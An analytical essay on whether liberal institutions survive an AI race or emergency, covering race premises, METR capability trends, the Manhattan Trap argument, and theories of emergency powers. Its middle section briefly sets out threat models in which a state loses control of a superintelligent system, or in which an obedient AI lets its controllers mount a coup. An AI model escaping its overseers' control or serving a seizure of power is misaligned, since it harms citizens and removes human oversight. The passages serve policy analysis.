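# Whether Liberal Institutions Can Survive an AI Arms Race or a Crisis

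## Which institutions are at stake and what threatens them

Liberal institutions are the arrangements that limit power and protect individuals: the rule of law, independent courts, elected legislatures, a free press, civil liberties, private property and contract. Governments have set some of them aside in most major wars and in many lesser crises, arguing that speed, secrecy or unity of command mattered more for the time being. Artificial intelligence gives governments new grounds for doing so. States and companies are competing to build the most capable systems because each fears that another will lead, and the systems themselves may cause a disaster.

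Warnings of such a disaster grew sharper in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in his personal capacity, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months either a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. His view is an outlier. According to the same article, most people in the small circle that studies these risks still put them a few years off, and many critics dispute the premises. But even a false alarm can lead presidents and legislators to suspend rights if they believe it.

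### Liberal institutions, democracy and classical liberalism

Liberal institutions limit what anyone who holds power may do with it, and give other people ways to stop them. Democracy is rule by the citizens, directly or through people they elect. Classical liberalism is the doctrine that the state should do little beyond keeping order, enforcing contracts and defending the country. The three often occur together, but something close to each has existed without the other two.

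The German Empire around 1900 had many liberal institutions. Its judges were independent, a civil code applied to the whole country, and the government needed the elected Reichstag to pass its laws and budgets. But the emperor chose the chancellor and voters could not remove him, and the state had already made insurance against sickness, accident and old age compulsory, which many classical liberals had opposed. In classical Athens, male citizens ruled directly and paid themselves from public funds to sit on juries, but an individual had little protection against them. After the sea battle of Arginusae in 406 BC, the assembly condemned eight generals to death in a single vote, despite the objection that each man had a right to his own trial. Chile after the coup of 1973 had the economic part of classical liberalism and little else. The military junta cut tariffs, freed prices and sold state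 companies, but it also closed Congress, banned parties and censored the press.

The categories overlap in an elected legislature, which both limits the executive and lets voters rule, but elsewhere the difference between them matters in practice. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals before the US Congress for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and mandatory incident reporting. A classical liberal might object to all of them, but they are compatible with liberal institutions if a legislature passes them openly and companies can contest them in court. The same article cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". A president who responded by seizing data centres without legal process could fairly claim to be acting democratically, but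 would still be breaking liberal institutions.

### Emergencies and races

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only after declaring an emergency or while facing one. Their justification rests mostly on the expectation that an emergency, being acute, will end. Citizens accept these powers because they expect the ordinary rules to return.

An AI race is a competition between states or companies in which each speeds up AI development for fear that another will lead. It is drawn out and has no agreed finish line. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do basically any cognitive task a human can. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, points out that there will be no official notice when someone reaches AGI, and that a form of it arguably exists already. Experts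 also disagree about what the competitors are racing for. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, share no single definition of the race.

In an emergency, a government asks for one large exception, which people notice, whereas in a race it can ask for many small ones over several years, such as waiving a permit, not passing a rule or classifying a programme. Each seems minor compared with the prospect of losing the race. Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings discussion, notes that the Trump administration often cites the race with China to explain its push for more energy production and for limits on the regulation of AI companies. Edelman thinks the race in the United States is largely a justification that officials give for policies they have already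 chosen. If he is right, ending the real competition would not by itself end the pressure, because officials could still cite the race.

Fear alone can turn a race into an emergency. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, warn that the leaders of a nuclear power might strike first if they come to believe that a rival's AI will soon let it destroy or block their nuclear forces. James Fearon, in the same publication, doubts that AGI could deliver a disarming strike at all, because the attacker could never test the plan in reality and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements or cut systems off from networks. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a strike would work, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because Mueller's argument requires only that leaders believe it would.

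Contributors to the same collection disagree about how fast the race should go. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long, murky period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage argues that the pace itself is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and the resulting accidents become more serious as the systems become more powerful. Either problem could lead to a crisis, and the two proposed remedies conflict.

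A politician can also call the race an emergency. AP reported that in December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said the country should treat AI development as a national emergency. Sanders wants to stop the race, which shows that people who fear the technology can make this claim as readily as people who fear a rival. He has proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, but through a statute, which is the ordinary route. Calling something an emergency does not suspend ordinary rules unless the government also uses emergency powers.

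A shock can also turn into a lasting contest. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) describes how American restrictions on Huawei, and then the 2022 and 2023 export controls on advanced chips, jolted the Chinese leadership. It responded with a programme to produce nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home, and its latest five-year plan still calls for "extraordinary measures". This case concerns industrial policy, not civil rights, but it shows a pattern to watch for, in which an exceptional effort continues after the shock that prompted it has passed.

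### Who is competing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In September 2026, the heads of the five American developers and the chip designer Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. AP notes that the accord is voluntary.

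There is one race between companies and another between countries, a distinction Chan also draws in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. Companies disagree with one another, and some disagree with the US government, about whether to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

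The United States leads on the usual measure, the quality of the best models. Chan put the Chinese lag in April 2026 at "several months or more"; Edelman, in the Brookings discussion, says that estimates of three, six and eighteen months all have defenders. Money and computing power explain much of the gap. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. US export controls also keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers.

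But Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are mostly running other races. One is for efficiency, getting more performance from less computing power. Another is for adoption. Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and adapt them. A third is for AI in physical things such as cars, drones and robots. China is also trying to make its own chips, and domestic products took nearly 41% of its AI-chip market in 2025. An analyst interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School also sees several contests and says the one that counts in the end is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and society.

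Secrecy and central command are at least superficially plausible if the advantage goes to whoever first builds a superior AI system, though whether they would help is the central issue in the case for racing. If the advantage depends instead on how well a country's firms, hospitals and schools use AI over a decade or two, it is much harder to say what suspending a court or silencing a newspaper would gain.

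### How fast the systems are improving

The most widely cited measure of speed is the task horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often as the human time rises. In its simplest form the curve that researchers fit to the results is

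P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon of the same model is shorter.

METR (2026) estimated in January, using a revised set of tasks, that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The older set had given 165 days. Over the two years between US congressional elections, the horizon would grow nearly fiftyfold at the faster rate and a little over twentyfold at the slower one. At either rate, the systems a legislature debates at the start of its term are far weaker than those in use at the end.

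Work published since January supports the trend, with some large reservations. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially while judgement lags. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Later that month, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the earlier analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons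 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some doublings of a model's time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

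A more basic complaint is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from internal company figures that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of the length that extrapolation from the benchmarks suggests. He also argues that the length of real tasks models can complete is growing much more slowly than the charts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Both findings can be true, because a model can quickly get better at succeeding half the time and still be unreliable. The four-month figure is best taken as the pace of improvement on well-specified software tasks, and progress elsewhere is probably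 no faster.

### Three meanings of "preserved"

An institution may stay in force throughout a crisis. The United States held its 1864 presidential election on schedule in the middle of a civil war, though Abraham Lincoln expected for part of that summer to lose it. To show that an institution stayed in force, we need examples of it working against the government's interests, such as officials obeying a judgment against the government or an editor staying out of prison after publishing a damaging story. It is not enough that courts sat and newspapers appeared. If the government never tried to overstep, we can learn little from the record about whether anyone could have stopped it.

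A government may also suspend an institution and later restore it. The British Parliament postponed the general election due by 1940, extending its own life a year at a time, and in 1945 the voters turned out the wartime prime minister. Showing that an institution has been restored requires the dates on which the suspension began and ended, and a comparison of the institution before and after. The repeal of a decree is not enough, because the agencies, files and legal precedents created under it may remain. Historians and economists call this the ratchet effect, the tendency of state power to grow in a crisis and not shrink fully afterwards. Restoring the institution also does not give back the years that people spent in detention during the suspension.

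A third possibility is that an institution keeps its form but loses its effect. Under Augustus, the Roman senate still met and citizens still elected consuls, but he commanded most of the legions and his favour largely decided who won. This is the hardest of the three to detect because the law looks the same. The signs appear in practice, such as when judges hear every security case but never rule against the government, a legislature renews a power each year without debate, or inspectors may enter a building but not see what they came to inspect.

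A recent case from the AI industry suggests how one might judge the last of these. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that its models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR is not itself a liberal institution, since it is a private body whose access, as Mother Jones points out, depends on company policy. Its check was still useful because it could tell readers that redactions had occurred and which conclusions rested on the redacted material. Without that right, outsiders could not have distinguished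 a complete report from one missing most of its key evidence.

A country can preserve one liberal institution while suspending another. Americans voted in 1864 while Lincoln had suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention. A general verdict that "the constitution survived" may hide such differences, so each institution has to be considered separately.

Restoring a suspended right also depends on the emergency having a recognisable end. Observers can tell when a war is over, but an AI race has no agreed finishing line. If a government suspends a right until it wins the race, citizens could wait indefinitely for the right to return without anyone having openly abolished it.

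## Whether winning an AI race protects liberal institutions or weakens them

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI say that liberal government depends on it. They seldom set out the whole argument, which needs five premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI will give the first state that holds it a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
2. An authoritarian state, in practice China, could be first.
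3. Its dominance would end liberal government in other countries.
4. Racing makes that outcome less likely.
5. The damage that racing does to liberal institutions at home is smaller, or a country can undo it later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and he wanted the democracies to have it first. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Officials now make the case more loosely. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk'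 on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Dario Amodei wants democracies to slow AI development while staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. They would first admit outside evaluators, then agree on limits with other companies in democracies, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. But he would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026). On this view, a country a year ahead can spend most of that year on safety and still be first, whereas a country a month ahead would have almost no time for it. That is why Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and supports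 tighter controls on chips.

Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). But he shares Amodei's aim of keeping China behind.

### How well the premises hold

A lead in AI could be decisive only under demanding conditions, two of which Katzke and Futerman (2024) name in *The Manhattan Trap*. The leader's military capability would have to jump very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual rise. The leader would also have to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, because a state that can still retaliate can resist coercion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider such capabilities speculative and cite an analysis that finds a decisive advantage unlikely. Bauschard, who writes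 a newsletter on education and AI, adds that a country with a better model still has to source minerals, build factories and train units to field drones, and that a country can lead in models while trailing in robotics.

Amodei reports that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors across the industry, which supports the premise. If he is right, a lead of a few months could compound into a much larger one. This evidence makes a temporary advantage in one field, such as cyberattack, plausible, but nobody has shown how a lead in AI would let its holder dictate terms to a nuclear power.

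China is the obvious candidate for an authoritarian winner. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked China second only to the United States in AI and considered it the country most likely to overtake the US. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July his company, Anthropic, was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Yet Anthropic also argues that the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The danger looks real but far from inevitable, and smaller still if, as Chan argues, Chinese policymakers are mostly competing in other races.

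It is harder to estimate what a dominant China would do with its power. Amodei fears that it would dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, and that AI would make authoritarian rule much harder to escape. China might have the capacity to dominate without intending to, but a liberal state would be unwise to rely on that. A better objection is that if fear of the other side's dominance justifies an American race, it gives China's leaders a reason to race too. The Korea Times reports that Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten political, institutional and ideological security. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

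Racing might keep the United States ahead, but it might also make China try harder or strike sooner, which would weaken the claim that racing lowers the risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Export controls have had mixed results. China has kept narrowing the gap despite them, according to NDTV, although nobody can observe how close it would be without them.

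"Racing" also covers largely unrelated measures, such as restricting a rival's access to chips, subsidising domestic power stations and exempting domestic companies from safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power and that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. These are a blogger's rough figures, and they do not apply to a unilateral halt. But even if the true effect of those demands is several times larger, abandoning safety rules would add little to the American lead.

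A unilateral halt is a harder case. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes telling companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do, because that could worsen the odds if the race continues. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a post on his blog, thezvi. He argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

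Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In their letter (reproduced on the blog thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), they blame the competitive pressure that companies and countries face. So some of those who race don't think racing is best but see no safe way to stop.

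Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits, though it does not make his argument wrong.

Advocates of racing say least about the damage at home, though Amodei says more than most. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he draws absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and worries about having too few "fingers on the button". According to Axios, he also ranks AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. These limits are sensible, but stating them in an essay doesn't bind anyone. The claim that winning protects liberal institutions depends on those institutions being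 able to enforce the limits during the race and after someone has won.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman challenge the argument using its own assumptions. They grant, without defending it, that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude from these assumptions that a state would have to survive three dangers, one after another, to win.

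The first danger is a pre-emptive attack by the rival, perhaps a cyberattack or a limited strike, which Mueller and Brundage also feared. The paper rejects three reasons to think the rival would hold back. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The racing state might hide its project, but data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage adds to the danger, because the rival keeps up by stealing if the project leaks and may see force as the only option left if it does not.

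A state that avoids war must still keep control of the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive advantage. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could also overwhelm its owner. AI could produce such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Competition also draws resources away from that work.

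The last danger is to liberal government itself. If the United States won the race with an AI that obeyed orders, whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same kind of advantage over other Americans as over foreign states. A coup would become far easier, and courts and elections would survive only if the controllers wanted them to. An AI might put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. But deciding which principles it should follow, and who may change them, takes time and public debate, which a secret race does not allow.

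The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs: 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 to the racer and 0 to the other. (Their table prints the last pair in the reverse of the usual order.) Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then

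value of holding back = 10p

value of racing = 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, which means when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Verification would therefore not have to be perfect. The paper also predicts that verification would be feasible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals could observe from outside, and inspectors could distinguish the project from civilian AI.

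The threshold depends heavily on those payoffs. The paper assumes that states put survival first, so a state that holds back alone and ends up at its rival's mercy might score that outcome at −10 instead of 0. The threshold would then rise from 11% to about 58%. A government that thought it could control the system might value winning alone above mutual restraint, and then no amount of trust would stop it from racing. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the three dangers make such a belief irrational, but a government can be wrong about its own prospects.

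One of their own examples supports the reply. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it refrains, with results it considers equally bad. A state that puts survival first would build the system. It would refrain only if the chance of China building one fell below 10%, so the decision depends on how much assurance verification can provide.

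Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspection looks less justified now. They assume that a superintelligence project would be separate from the civilian economy and therefore easy to inspect. But according to Amodei, commercial developers are already using AI to build its successors. Inspectors might find no separate project, only companies that use the same models and chips for ordinary products and internal research. Katzke and Futerman do concede in a footnote that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

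Patell and Guest report that researchers also disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, though one case is weak evidence.

An advocate of racing could also drop the premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and argue for pursuing a broad technological lead instead. Katzke and Futerman expressly exclude that policy from their argument, and it is close to what most American officials seem to want. But the advocate could then no longer claim that losing would end liberal government, and so would have a weaker case for suspending parts of it at home.

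None of these replies does much to address the domestic danger. Advocates can say that several competing companies, rather than one secret project, are developing American AI, and this does help as long as the companies remain roughly level. But the case for racing assumes that the first holder of superintelligence could overpower China, and such a holder could presumably overpower its American competitors too, which would make it a danger to the United States itself.

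### Showing a rival restraint

One middle course between racing for dominance and agreeing not to build powerful AI is for the United States to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how it could persuade them that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. The aim is to make preventive war less likely. This would serve the United States' own interests, since it would give up an option it may not want in return for a lower risk of attack.

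Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that seems severe today might mean nothing to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and power may alter those who hold it. Making a sacrifice in advance does not help much, since an aggressive government would gladly do the same to avoid attack, then wait and break its word. Public promises are more credible in principle, because breaking them damages a government's reputation, but a state that no longer needs other states may not care.

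Patell and Guest are more optimistic about a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. It is unclear how large the deposit would have to be, or whether an AI-armed government could simply take it back. AI that cannot or will not help with such an attack would be an even stronger guarantee, but developers do not know how to build it reliably, and rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret system that would help.

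These objections are severe if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. They are weaker if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible or expects it to be temporary, because it then needs only enough reassurance to make war not worth the risk.

Some of the proposed measures would also protect liberal institutions at home, because a legislature that can stop a president from attacking China is harder to ignore on domestic matters too. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could demand consultation before a first strike, close loopholes that let presidents withhold notice of covert action, and end the special status that keeps some secret weapons programmes hidden from most of its members. These measures would not stop a government determined to break the law, but they would make it clear to officials and voters when it had done so. A country that weakens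 its legislature to move faster loses this source of credibility.

### A comparison with illustrative numbers

People who argue for racing compare two ways of losing liberal government. The following probabilities are invented, only to show how the comparison works.

| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| A rival becomes dominant | 30% | 15% |
| Liberal government fails at home | 5% | 25% |
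| Total | 35% | 40% |

Racing halves the risk of falling to a rival but still leaves the country worse off overall, because the risk of failure from within rises by more. The total risk would be unchanged if the risk of failure from within rose only to 20%. This total treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive, so a country that falls to a rival is not also counted as having failed from within.

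Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Racing comes out ahead if foreign domination is more than a third worse than home-grown authoritarianism, or if the country would later recover from half of the domestic failures. In the second case, the total risk of permanent loss is 32.5% without racing and 27.5% with it, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the damage is reversible. But the table leaves out war and loss of control. If racing adds five percentage points of risk from these, it is worthwhile only if the risk at home stays below 15%.

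Nobody knows exactly how much a measure would help in the race or harm liberal institutions, and the answer varies by measure. Chip controls might reduce a rival's chances while barely affecting American courts or elections. Exempting an AI programme from judicial review might speed it up by a few weeks but create a lasting danger. Anyone who proposes a measure to help win the race should therefore have to show how much that measure would help, rather than how valuable winning would be.

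### Whether race talk changes law

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and traces that belief through speeches and corporate submissions. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and warned of authoritarian regimes using AI against other countries. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

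Abiri, a law professor, argues that deregulating to win an AI race makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows innovation, and if the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads do not last. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight makes it easier for everyone, including a country's enemies, to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons.

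His point about how long leads last is the most persuasive, though benchmark scores are a poor measure of national power and faster AI self-improvement could make future leads last longer. The claim that rules do little harm rests partly on research into environmental regulation, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. A three-month delay to a frontier model may do more harm than that comparison suggests. But if three months are enough to lose the lead, it can change hands again just as quickly, so keeping it is a poor reason to give up oversight.

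In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order also presented state regulation as an obstacle to winning the race.

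The difference in method matters more for liberal institutions than the difference in policy. Congress can override state law within its constitutional powers, and voters can hold its members responsible. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order. Asking a court to strike one down is ordinary procedure, but a president who uses money granted by Congress to pressure state legislatures bypasses Congress after it refused to pass the policy.

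Competition with China looks more like the justification for overriding state AI rules than the cause. Not everyone who accepts the race accepts the override. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei criticised the moratorium in 2025 while his company spoke of the importance of America and its allies winning. The administration has also been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, according to NDTV, which is odd for a government that thinks the race urgent enough to override the states. Its defenders can reply that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, companies would have had a commercial interest in avoiding fifty sets of rules even if China made no AI.

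Under the EU's AI Act, duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or evaluate borrowers, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. People assessed by these systems must therefore wait longer for protections such as human oversight and record-keeping.

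Competition contributed to the postponement. Abiri notes that in April 2025 the European Commission declared its aim of becoming a global leader in AI, with an emphasis on competitiveness. But the EU was at least as worried about falling behind American companies as about domination by an authoritarian state, and that economic motive is far from the five premises. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which a government trying to remove every restraint would have been unlikely to do. The elected European Parliament and the Council of member governments approved the postponement, which set new dates. If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards are ready, late standards will no longer explain the delay, and competition will be the more likely cause.

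## Emergency powers and the rules meant to limit them

The EU postponed its AI rules by an ordinary vote, but emergency powers can let a government act before the legislature votes. Constitutional lawyers have argued for a century over whether rules can keep such powers temporary. Most of them were thinking of invasion, rebellion or terrorism, so their theories fit some aspects of an AI emergency better than others.

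### Dictatorship with a time limit

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had little reason to appoint a dictator needlessly. The dictator served at most six months and could not renew his term. He had power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the time limit.

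The Roman dictatorship was later used to justify the kind of rule it was meant to prevent. Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Caesar eventually held it for life. The encyclopaedia article *Crisis Government* attributes the change to the revolutionary generals of the civil wars. The time limit had worked while dictators expected to return to a class of equals who took turns in office, and it failed once commanders had armies personally loyal to them. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, doubts that the Roman system would suit a modern democracy, since no country with a Churchill in office would want to replace him when the danger was greatest.

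In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to keep the Roman idea and adapt its limits. He held that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship even when the nation's life is at stake, and he set eleven conditions for its use. A government should begin such a regime only if it is indispensable, should provide for its end at the outset, and should never let the future dictator decide that it is necessary. While the regime lasts, every measure needs a legal basis, must go no further than the crisis demands and must not be permanent. People from every part of the public that supports the constitution should take part, and those in charge must remain answerable. Someone other than the dictator should decide when to end the regime, it must not outlast the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to its earlier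 condition.

Most of Rossiter's rules are standards of conduct, and he names nobody to enforce them. The two that separate the person who decides from the person who gains power are more useful, because anyone can check whether a constitution meets them. The United States largely fails to meet them, since the president both declares a national emergency and exercises the powers that follow. Levinson and Balkin, whose article *Constitutional Dictatorship* shares its title with Rossiter's book, define the term as authority to make and apply binding decisions without timely legal checks, and they find elements of it in the modern presidency.

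### Whether law can bind the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought such conditions were futile. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that general rules presuppose normal circumstances. Nobody can list in advance every danger to a state or every measure that might meet it, so a constitution can at most name who may act. Somebody must decide whether an emergency exists and what to do, and rules cannot settle either question in advance. Schmitt concluded that whoever decides stands above the law, because he can suspend it.

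Legislatures may be unable to foresee what a crisis will require. The American legislators who wrote emergency statutes in the 1970s, for example, did not have swarms of AI agents in mind. But a legislature can still decide in advance who must confirm an emergency declaration, how long it lasts and who may inspect the results.

Schmitt could reply that someone must also decide whether to obey those procedures, and the Weimar Republic gives his argument some support. The Reichstag had the right to revoke emergency decrees, but when it did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. He could do this because the constitution let the president dissolve the body that was supposed to check him. This is evidence that the rule was badly designed, but only weak evidence that no rule could have worked.

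Oren Gross, another law professor, accepts in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that governments facing a grave danger do whatever they think necessary and that constitutional arguments seldom stop them. He worries that when judges approve a measure in a crisis, other judges will apply the precedent to ordinary cases, and that agencies set up for the emergency will remain after it ends. He would therefore leave the law as it is and have officials break it openly if they believe they must.

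Gross gives the example of a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall and will not say where. He would keep an absolute ban on torture. An interrogator who tortured the prisoner would have to admit it, and the public would then judge the act. The public could prosecute or dismiss the interrogator, or it could ratify the act, for instance through a law granting immunity. Even then, the victim might win compensation. Because officials cannot know beforehand how the public will respond, they have a reason to break the law only when the need seems overwhelming.

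The idea has a British precedent in the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who thought ministers must sometimes break the law and then ask Parliament for an Act of Indemnity. Owens and Pelizzo quote him in the *Introduction* to a comparative study of executive power.

Gross's model depends on officials being candid about what they did, and those with most to fear from the public's judgment have most reason to hide it. A president who sent troops to shut down a data centre would have to defend the decision in public, but one who secretly used a developer's models to monitor political opponents would have to do so only if someone leaked it. Ackerman adds that officials who have come to treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up fear so that they can keep doing it.

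Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule start from similar observations about weak courts and reach a nearly opposite conclusion. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that security and liberty trade off against each other, that a new threat makes security more valuable, and that the executive is best placed to balance the two because it has better information and can act quickly and secretly. They argue that judges generally defer in emergencies, and are right to, because they know less. They also doubt that executives are especially prone to panic or that emergency powers ratchet upwards. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they rely more on elections and public opinion than on law to restrain a president.

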